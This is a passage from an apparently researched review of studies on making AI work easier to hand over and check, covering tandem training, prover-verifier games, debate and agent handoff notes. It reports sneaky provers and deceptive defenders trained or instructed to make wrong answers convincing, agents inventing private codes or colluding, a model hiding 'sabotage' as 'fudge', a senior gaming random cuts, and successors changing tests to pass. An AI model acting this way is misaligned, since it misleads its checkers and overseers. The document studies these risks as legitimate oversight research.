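The junior predicted the tandem senior's reasoning better. Its surprise was 0.118, compared with 0.129 for the senior with ordinary training, which means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of 88.9% rather than 87.9%. The two models' predictions for the next token overlapped by 97.2% on average, compared with 95.7% after ordinary training. These changes are small, and on AIME, one of the hardest problem sets, the junior's surprise was the same for both seniors.

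Jiao and colleagues found that the tandem senior's reasoning was easier for the junior to predict than the ordinary senior's, but harder for the senior itself to predict. The tandem senior had therefore not simply become more predictable in general, for instance by writing in stock phrases.

Predictability was a poor guide to handoff robustness, though. The senior that stopped ordinary training early and the one with the strong penalty were equally predictable to the junior, and slightly more predictable than the tandem senior. Yet their robustness was 95.2% and 98.0%, respectively, while the tandem senior's was 99.8%. Training a model only to be predictable would miss part of what makes its work easy to take over.

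Wording may also matter. The ordinary senior wrote more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules than the junior. The tandem senior used more phrases that connect one step to the next than the ordinary senior did, including "This gives" and "That is".

Jiao and colleagues also had another model sort reasoning steps into those that make sense alone and those that need earlier text, such as "So L=3 works." The openings of steps that need earlier text were easier for the junior to predict when the tandem senior had written them, but steps that make sense alone showed almost no difference. Sorting steps by their first words, a cruder method, gave nearly the same result. So the tandem senior seems to have become better at leading into steps that depend on earlier ones. People would probably welcome this too, but nobody has tested whether they find such reasoning easier to continue.

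### Rewarding a single handoff

Many handoffs happen only once, and whoever takes over finishes the job without the first agent's help. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a senior model for this case. The senior writes a whole solution, the program cuts it at a random point 30% to 90% of the way through, and a frozen junior model tries to finish it. The senior earns 1 point if the junior gets the right answer and 0.1 if its own answer is right, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

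The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the senior and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the junior. The junior finished the senior's partial solutions more successfully when the senior had received tandem training rather than ordinary training, wherever the solutions were cut off. The senior's own accuracy on 500 competition problems was 77.0% after tandem training and 76.2% after ordinary training, and each tandem update took about 7% more computation. Ordinary training eventually made partial solutions less useful to the junior while the senior's accuracy held steady. This decline is more direct evidence of the problem that tandem training addresses than a comparison between unrelated models.

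With the random cut, a senior can't prevent a handoff by writing long sentences, but the cut makes another kind of gaming possible. The senior could state its answer in the first third of the solution, and the junior would only have to copy it. Lee and colleagues report that the trained senior's advantage was largest for very short beginnings. They take this as a sign of more informative reasoning, but it could also be a sign that the senior stated its answers early. With frequent switching, stating an answer early would help less if the junior could still lead the pair to a different answer later.

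The choice of junior also mattered. When a Llama model of similar size replaced the Qwen junior, the senior's accuracy was 74.0%, lower than after ordinary training. In a separate run with a Llama senior, accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% after ordinary training. Both runs used the same Llama junior, so the lower accuracy may come from that model rather than from a mismatch between partners.

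### Partners the model has never met

Developers rarely know who will take over from their model, so a model that had to train separately with every partner would be of limited use. *Allspark*, a preprint by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), offers some evidence that a model can apply what it learns with one partner to others. They trained a small model to alternate with a frozen copy of itself, updating it only on its own words, and then paired it with new and stronger partners.

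In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model took turns with a 4-billion-parameter one, which always gave the final answer. The larger model alone solved 96.9% of 128 mathematics problems. The pair solved 89.8% when the small model had ordinary training and 96.1% when it had been trained to take turns. On 128 logic questions, the larger model scored 81.2% alone, 79.6% with the ordinary partner and 82.8% with the partner trained to take turns. So training to take turns mostly kept the small model from lowering the larger one's accuracy. The researchers had also used these questions to select the version of the small model they tested, which may have inflated its results.

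The gains were larger on visual puzzles, where the partner-trained model worked with bigger models from other developers. It raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on how long Nemotron could reason. But these tests did not include a partner with ordinary training for comparison. The pairs were also asked for a final answer, even after reaching their reasoning limit, whereas the models working alone had to give one without being asked. This difference could account for some of the improvement.

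Liang and colleagues wanted to help strong models with few resources, so the new partners were always stronger than the trained model. Weak partners often can't ignore or repair confusing text as strong ones can. No one has tested whether a senior language model trained with one junior would suit a different weak partner, and the chess results with Stockfish give some reason to doubt it.

Jiao and colleagues propose training the senior with a varied pool of juniors, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one junior. West and colleagues suggest adjusting the pool during training by adding juniors that expose the senior's weaknesses and removing those it already works well with. Neither group has tried this yet.

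Some of the juniors in such a pool should resemble people. Chess has Maia because millions of move-by-move game records are available from players of known strength. Jiao and colleagues say that general-purpose language models have no comparably well-calibrated stand-ins for human skill levels, and they consider this the main obstacle to training for handoffs to people. A stand-in would need to make the mistakes that people make, so making a model smaller doesn't solve the problem. A small model may recite an obscure theorem and then lose track of a minus sign, while a student would keep track of the sign but not know the theorem.

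### Private codes

If both partners are trained, they can improve their joint score by inventing conventions that nobody else understands. Suppose the senior happens to write "note" before problems that are easier to solve by factoring. A junior that is also learning could start factoring whenever it reads the word. The pair would solve more problems, but a person reading the solution would not know why the junior chose that method.

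*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had learned human language drifted away from it when further training rewarded only task success. The agents' messages remained useful to each other. *Xeno-Interpretability* explains that when communication is limited or resource-intensive, joint training rewards agents for passing on only the distinctions their partners need. A human reader may need much more information than those messages contain.

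West and colleagues warn that if developers train both partners, the models could develop private codes. They recommend audits and constraints that tie the models to human language. They also note that models better at continuing each other's work could collude more effectively.

Freezing the junior removes much of the danger, because it can't learn a new meaning for "note". Some danger may remain, since the senior could still learn to use odd phrases that the junior happens to respond well to. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, the senior's text was more predictable to the junior after tandem training than after ordinary training, which is some evidence against this.

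*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a safeguard for systems in which several agents learn together. The agents all describe the same events, a procedure certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree, and the agents may then use only those terms when it matters. This reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with language models. But agents can agree and still mislead people. The same paper cites a report that OpenAI's model o3 consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning when it meant "sabotage". Two agents that shared this habit would pass the test unless a person also took part in it.

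## Can an AI be trained so that a weaker checker can catch its errors?

Tandem training rewards an AI for work that a weaker partner can continue. An obvious way to make finished solutions easier to check is to reward a large model for high scores from a small model, but the large model can learn to exploit the small model's mistakes, because a wrong solution gets the same reward as a right one with the same score.

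In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training the checker as well. They adapted the *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a small model, the *verifier*, scores them. In its helpful role, the prover gets the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In its sneaky role, it gets the most reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier then trains on the solutions that fooled it.

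### What the game aims for

Checkability combines completeness and soundness. Here h(x) is the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and v is the verifier's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover s from the same model family, whenever s(x) is incorrect, v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Soundness covers only provers from the same family, so a stronger prover might still deceive the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions can hold, assuming that the prover could produce any solution to any problem. An outcome is stable if neither side gains by changing its strategy when the verifier commits first and the prover responds as well as it can. Real language models can't produce every solution, and training may not find the stable outcome,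 so the researchers aimed for approximate versions of the conditions, in which the helpful prover is usually right and believed, and the verifier withstands a limited set of attacks.

### One round of training

The experiment used school arithmetic problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier's original training had taken about a thousandth of the computation that the prover's had. Each round went as follows:

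1. The researchers collected solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the verifier trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learned to score the right one higher.
3. A fresh copy of the prover attempted a separate set of problems. Its prompt assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
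4. The round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful role's right ones.
5. Solutions from the new prover joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

In step 2, training increases log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where V is the verifier's score and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm is −0.13 if the right solution scores two points higher and −2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the verifier ranks wrongly affect training most.

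OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of the sneaky prover's solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A first-round solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then states that 5 × 9 = 36. A verifier that had learned to recheck multiplication would catch this. A third-round solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both products are correct, so the checker has to compare the solution with the problem to find the error.

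In step 3, the reward depends on V′, which is how far a solution's score exceeds the average for solutions to that problem in that role. A solution suits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The reward is:

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose the helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.3 below average and an incorrect one that scores 0.7 above average. The correct solution gets a reward of −1 and the incorrect one gets −0.7. The theory requires the opposite order, since any solution that fits the prover's role should get a higher reward than any that doesn't.

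Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows this order, but training with it worked less well. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly became so different in style that the verifier could separate them without learning much about correctness. A very small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout that training. With the reward they adopted, the same classifier was close to chance by the last round.

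The verifiers did become harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them, using three different rewards, the provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none of the three attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. The researchers acknowledge that other attacks might still have worked.

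### Forty-five seconds per solution

To find out whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions as right or wrong, with 45 seconds per solution. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper and got no feedback on whether their verdicts were correct. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

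The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They were slower when judging solutions from a model trained only for correct answers, and according to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors. The drop in accuracy was largest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a check would be most useful.

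Over successive rounds of checkability training, the contractors checked solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. So the training seems to have preserved legibility rather than improved it beyond its starting level.

Length could explain part of the difference. The model trained only for correctness began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually reached the maximum length. A person with 45 seconds may misjudge a long solution because they can't finish reading it. A limit on length might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a verifier, but the experiment didn't test this. Length was probably not the only problem, because the solutions from late in training were also largely unintelligible.

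The main test included the helpful prover's accidental errors but not deliberately misleading solutions. People judged misleading solutions only in an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. One third-round solution had 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was that two flatmates needed four gallons of paint instead of three. The rest of the argument was coherent.

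Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have improved their accuracy in later rounds, but fatigue could have caused the decline in accuracy. If the decline is real, the training also produced a model that is better at misleading people. The researchers suggest using such a model to train AI critics, but a developer would have to make sure nobody deployed it in its sneaky role by mistake.

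### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. OpenAI says that training for checkability raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

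A loss of accuracy this large can cancel the benefit of easier checking. Suppose people misjudge 30% of the solutions from the 80% accurate model and 15% of those from the 60% accurate one. These error rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the "nearly twice" that OpenAI reported. The table shows what people would accept out of 1,000 solutions if they misjudged right and wrong solutions equally often.

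| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness (80% accurate) | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| Trained for checkability (60% accurate) | 510 | 60 | 10.5% |
| Checkable without a tax (80% accurate) | 680 | 30 | 4.2% |

The checkable model does slightly worse than the model trained for correctness, even though people judge its solutions much more accurately. If training for checkability didn't reduce the model's accuracy, it would more than halve the share of accepted work that is wrong. Giving up some accuracy for checkability would make more sense if the errors that got through were especially harmful, or if the model might be trying to mislead its checkers.

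Some of the tax may come from how Kirchner and colleagues set up the training. They used one model with different prompts as both the helpful and sneaky provers. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because training the sneaky role interfered with the helpful one. The prover also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Messy exploration may help a model find the answer but make its solution harder to check.

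The comparison also lacks a useful control, a model whose correctness training stopped earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more legible. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped earlier but knew of no principled way to choose when. If stopping at 60% accuracy had produced equally legible solutions, the verifier would have added nothing for human readers.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

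Training behaved similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computation. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would "define some useful concepts" and then answered 385 dollars. A verifier that small may be unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, in which case its scores reward text for reasons unrelated to correctness.

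In contrast, when the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A capable verifier may also be able to follow, or fill in, reasoning that a person can't, so training may do little to make the prover write it out. The researchers hadn't tuned the training separately for each size, so better settings might have improved the results at both extremes of verifier size.

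If the lower limit is real, a developer who builds ever larger provers with the same verifier will eventually find that the verifier is too small. Enlarging the verifier as well might keep training stable while solutions become harder for people to check.

### Leaving the solver alone

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the text that justifies it, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a *solver* only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier. Like the prover, the translator has an honest role and a sneaky one. The honest translator must keep the solver's final answer, while the sneaky one receives the correct answer and argues for a different one.

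The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school arithmetic problems after training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This is largely due to the design, because a translator that copies the solver's final answer will be as accurate as the solver even if its explanation is poor.

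The ordinary game also did much worse here than in Kirchner and colleagues' original experiment. It achieved about a quarter of the accuracy gain from training for correctness, compared with half in theirs. Kim and Lee had changed several details, and they acknowledge that another main cause of their prover's low accuracy may have been that it did not reason privately before writing its proof. The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% therefore probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs.

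The evidence that the translations are easier to check is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier improved. The honest translations also became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, and they don't report how often the trained verifier caught a wrong answer. A preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size brought only limited improvements in legibility.

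### Can a translation hide the solver's error?

In Kim and Lee's experiment, a translation is "faithful" if it gives the same final answer as the solver. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator presents those wrong answers as neatly as it can. If the solver's draft contained an obvious slip, the translator might remove it.

The training reward does little to prevent this. For each problem, the honest translator writes four versions, and v′ is how many standard deviations a version's score lies above the average of the four.

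| Honest translation | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, average score or below | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, score above average | +v′ | −v′ |

The reward penalises unconvincing versions of wrong answers more than convincing ones, although the entry −v′ is meant to discourage the convincing ones. Among four numbers, none can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so a convincing version of a wrong answer loses at most 1.73, while one that the verifier finds doubtful loses 2. Versions that the verifier rates only slightly above average do lose less than the most convincing ones. A translator that corrected the solver's mistake would also lose 2.

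Any protection has to come from the verifier, which trains on translations of both wrong and right answers. Kim and Lee's proof also shows that when the solver is wrong, both translators try to trick the verifier.

In one example from their experiment, the translation is correct but no easier to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The untrained translator keeps both steps. After eight rounds of training, the honest translator's output includes yesterday's 42, today's 126 and the total of 168, but omits the addition.

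The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two steps but ends with 126. Someone who checked only the written steps would find no error in either version. To tell them apart, the reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing addition, which is easy here but might not be in a research proof. Roytburg and colleagues warn that coherent reasoning may skip steps that only a strong model can fill in.

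A simple safeguard would be to keep the solver's original work and let the checker consult it. A separate model could also compare the original with the translation and flag any step that the translator dropped or repaired. Neither safeguard would help much if the original was unintelligible.

### Rewarding reasoning that stands alone

Training with a different reward, and without a sneaky role, also avoided a loss of accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning contains enough information for a reader to reach a definite answer. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scored 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

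Ordinary training for correct answers lowered this score for a small Qwen model on 17 of 40 tasks. When Yu and colleagues added the score to the reward, the score rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The model could have inflated the score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained after the researchers removed paraphrases of the question, which removes most of this concern.

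This result shows that training can make reasoning more complete without a large loss in performance. But it is weak evidence that a less capable checker would catch more errors, because GPT-4o-mini was chosen for its strength. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can still get a high one.

The researchers also tried first training the model on example explanations that a stronger model, o3-mini, had written as if for a student. They did this on eight tasks where the model's own reasoning had explained almost nothing. With 64 examples, the score reached about 0.65 by the end of the later training for correct answers, compared with less than 0.1 without examples. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The gain in accuracy may not come from clearer writing, because the examples taught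 the model how to solve the tasks as well as how to explain them.

### Letting the checker ask questions

Some recent work trains neither model and instead lets the verifier question the prover. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could challenge it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also instructed to keep its defence convincing and knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%.

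These rates are low, but they measure only soundness, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 0%. Sonnet also hadn't been trained against Haiku, and a model that had been might fool it much more often. Early in the original prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover could easily fool the verifier after some training against it. The paper also says that its two deceptive strategies don't represent every strategy a prover might adopt.

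In theory, more rounds of questioning can make mistakes exponentially rarer. But *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the verifier must be able to confirm valid replies and spot errors before fatigue ends the questioning. A model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. In the paper's experiments, the strong results on graduate-level questions came from chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover. Extra rounds probably help a person with the relevant background more than one who doesn't know what to ask.

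### Can weaker models stand in for people?

Kirchner and colleagues used small models as checkers because they are cheaper than people and come in many sizes, so researchers can vary the gap in ability. They were surprised that the benefits seemed to transfer to people. Solutions that were easier for the small verifier to check were also easier for people to check, and the pilot suggested that solutions that fooled the verifier were harder for people to catch. This is the best evidence that a small model can stand in for a human checker during training.

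However, the people in that experiment were probably limited by time rather than ability, since most adults can solve a school arithmetic problem if they have a few minutes. The verifier, by contrast, had as long as it needed but much less ability than the prover. The result therefore applies more to a busy reviewer than to a doctor who has plenty of time to check a diagnosis but lacks the training to make it herself.

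School arithmetic also suits this kind of transfer because small models and people can check it in much the same way, by redoing each step. In subjects that depend more on knowledge, answers that a small model can check easily may still be hard for a person to check. There was a similar mismatch in training, where the reasoning traces that worked best for small models were the ones people found hardest to read.

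In the same study, Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version of the game without roles, in which the prover just tried to convince the verifier. The verifier became somewhat more robust over the rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions. This is weak evidence because it comes from the flawed pilot, but it suggests that improving a verifier doesn't always help a human reader.

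Debate offers a more direct comparison, since Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose by about 16 points. The models' results varied widely when they judged without any belief planted beforehand:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
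| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, the smallest model in the table, were statistically significant. A researcher who tested debate only on GPT-5.2 would have recommended it, but one who tested it only on Gemma would have concluded that it does serious harm.

Most of these models already had the right answer, so they had less to gain than the human judges, who started at 41.3%. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to believe something true or false about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, a gain closer to people's, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. But a model instructed to hold a belief may not resemble a person who really holds it. The judges chose between factual claims rather than checking worked solutions, so these results don't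 directly contradict those of Kirchner and colleagues.

Models also differ in how they respond to a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o did better with a stronger adviser and worse with a weaker one, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B was equally swayed by both. Developers who want a model to stand in for people would need to know which pattern their intended users follow.

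A small model that is a good substitute for human checkers may stop being one as the AI it checks improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which every method, including debate, the most successful, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. People and small models could fall behind at different rates, so a verifier that matched human checkers on one model would need to be tested against people again on the next.

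## What should be handed over, and when?

Training can make a model's work easier to take over. Most people who use an AI can't retrain it, but they can choose when to hand over unfinished work and what to pass on with it. Several recent experiments test these choices by having one AI agent take over from another, though in some the second agent was about as capable as the first.

### What the files leave out

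A half-repaired program doesn't show what its author tried and abandoned, or whether the latest change worked. To measure how much this missing information hinders a successor, KC and Budathoki had a Qwen model start 75 repairs to open-source programs. They stopped it at up to three points in each repair: after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. This produced 181 partly finished repairs.

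Three models of similar size then continued every repair four times, once with only the files and once each with the files plus a full log, a summary or a structured note. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the official tests and the median number of steps, counting both the successor's actions and its tools' results.

| Successor | Files only | With full log | With summary | With structured note |
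|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99 steps) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49 steps) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175 steps) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Every kind of history cut the median number of steps, by between 20% and 59%. The effect on success was less consistent. The notes significantly raised success rates only for Devstral, while the full log did so for all three models. However, the log's gains for Qwen and Gemma were only just significant, and the researchers didn't adjust for making nine comparisons. Devstral, which did worst with the files alone, gained most from the history. This is encouraging for weaker partners, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

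Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 cases, the program was already correct when the predecessor stopped. Devstral kept it correct 77% of the time with the files alone and 98% of the time with a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of its 17 extra successes with a summary. Among the 110 repairs that still needed finishing, the summary added three successes and the full log added 12. Gemma finished slightly fewer of these with either kind of note than with none.

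History seemed to matter most after a failed test. Of the 31 repairs in which the predecessor had reached that point, Devstral completed 6 with the files alone and 12 with the log or the summary.

With the log, the successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with either note. Even so, successors with the log processed at least 50% less text over the whole run than those with only the files, because they needed to explore less. The notes reduced processing by a similar amount, not counting the work of writing them.

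### A worked example

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished repair simple enough to show what belongs in a handoff note. The function to be fixed is called slugify, a common name for code that turns a title such as "My First Post" into "my-first-post" for a web address. When the first agent stopped, two tests passed and one failed. The agent had rejected one approach and proposed another, but it hadn't fixed the function. It had also been told not to change the test file.

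A note for the successor could have these five lines:

| Line in the note | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Two tests pass and one fails. | The successor breaks something that already works. |
| Rejected: a loop that replaces hyphens. | The successor spends time on the same loop. |
| Untested idea: normalise the separators. | The successor has to look for an approach from scratch. |
| No fix in place, and no successful test run since. | The successor reports the job as finished. |
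| Do not edit the test file. | The successor makes the failing test pass by changing the test. |

The word "untested" matters as much as the idea, because without it the successor could mistake a guess for a finding. The note would be better if it also gave the command that runs the tests, the failing test's exact output and the reason for rejecting the loop.

The structured notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment had fields for most of this. A program filled in the facts it could get from the logs, such as the changed files and the latest test command, so these didn't depend on a model's account of its own work. A model wrote the rest, including what remained uncertain and what the successor might need to undo.

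In one repair to Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor given the structured note succeeded. The note included the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the structured note didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. The successor given that note failed, while those given the log or the summary succeeded. In another Sphinx repair, only the successor given the full log succeeded. Each successor made only one attempt, so luck may have played a part, but the results suggest giving the successor a short note along with access to the full log.

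### Prose or fixed fields?

The slugify repair is one of 1,039 tasks in HSC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that take over work. In 300 of them, the successor must find the code relevant to an unsolved problem. In the other 739, it must continue a conversation, a customer's order or a report on a repair without contradicting what was already settled. Six models took over from GPT-5. They received either the last part of its transcript or a structured note of the same length that GPT-4.1 wrote from the whole history.

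All six models found the relevant code better with the structured note. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right lines and penalises including wrong ones. The notes kept 93% of the relevant file names that GPT-5 had come across, while the ends of the transcripts kept only 13%. But no model scored above 0.263, so knowing the right file often wasn't enough to find the right lines.

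The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a wider choice of handoff material on the 739 continuation tasks:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Last part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 often failed to work out the current state. The last row is partly a test of copying, because its input included much of what the model had to report. Still, the 27-point gap suggests that a note should state the current state directly rather than leave the successor to infer it from a list of events.

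Structured notes may have a smaller advantage over prose summaries than the table suggests, because a length limit cut off many of the summaries. Among the 429 tasks with complete summaries and equal access to the history, the average share of requirements met was still three percentage points higher with structured notes.

The advantage of structured notes over transcripts is less reliable, because it depended on which requirements counted. When Li, Maeda and colleagues also required the successor to report the order's status correctly in a second field, structured notes went from helping all six models to apparently hurting five of them. For Claude Sonnet 5, a gain of 9.1 points in fully correct tasks became a loss of 9.9. Most of these losses could be chance, but the reversal makes it hard to recommend a handover format without knowing what the successor will have to do.

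Test results often got lost as well. Across the six models, successors reported them adequately in 13% of the repair tasks when given a transcript and 39% when given a structured note. The scoring used automatic keyword matching, so it may have missed some good paraphrases.

Successors occasionally had the right information but didn't act on it. In 19 order tasks, an earlier agent had already updated the customer's address, and this was recorded in both the transcript and the note. Successors with the structured note repeated the update in two of 114 attempts.

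### Notes written from other notes

On a long job, work may change hands many times. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied what happens to knowledge along such a chain. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps but doesn't explain how they work. Two of the lamps indicate the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the player has made one further move.

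An agent plays one *life*, which ends when it wins, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that stops the game. It scores from 0 to 5 marks for how far it gets. The layout changes between lives but the rules don't, so a successor gains nothing from a list of winning moves. The rules of each game fit in 300 characters. Across all the games, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information about the game and 4.96 with a note of that length from the game's designer.

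Liu then compared four ways of passing knowledge along over eight lives. The scores below are GPT-6.1 Sol's averages for the last four lives, in the ten games where handoffs hurt its performance most.

| Condition | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | A note of 300 characters | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
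| Record relay | The record of every earlier life | There is no note | 4.29 |
| Memory | The same agent plays every life and keeps its history | There is no note | 4.24 |

Each condition differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts. Writing M, F, C and R for the scores under Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

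Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, since a newcomer with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every life. Compressing that record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note instead of from the full record lowered it by another 1.82 marks, 70% of the total loss.

The split was similar for GPT-6 Astra, where repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss. The share was only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because that model also lost a lot when it condensed the full record just once.

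Liu picked these games because they had the largest losses. This probably exaggerates the effect, since Relay may just have had bad luck in some of them. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 marks, and letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 marks, which is still more than half the loss.

The likely explanation is that agents write down conclusions and leave out observations they can't yet explain. One life in the game with the dials and lamps may show only that a lamp blinked before the game stopped. Comparing that with three other lives might reveal the rule, but the observation has usually been lost by then. GPT-6.1 Sol's results fit this explanation. It lost almost nothing in the games it could solve within two lives (0.03 marks), and most in those it solved after the fourth life or never (1.01 marks).

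Notes scored no better when Liu told the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open (1.57, compared with 1.65 for the plain request). Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for unexplained observations. Fixed fields can help organise what a writer knows, as in the slugify note, but they can't add what the writer hasn't worked out.

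For long jobs, this is a good reason to keep the full record and write every new note from it. Many agent systems instead keep a running summary and fold new events into it, which is close to the Relay condition. The experiment gives less evidence about weaker successors, because every agent in a chain was a copy of the same model. A weaker one might not use the full record as well.

### Three signs that work is ready to pass on

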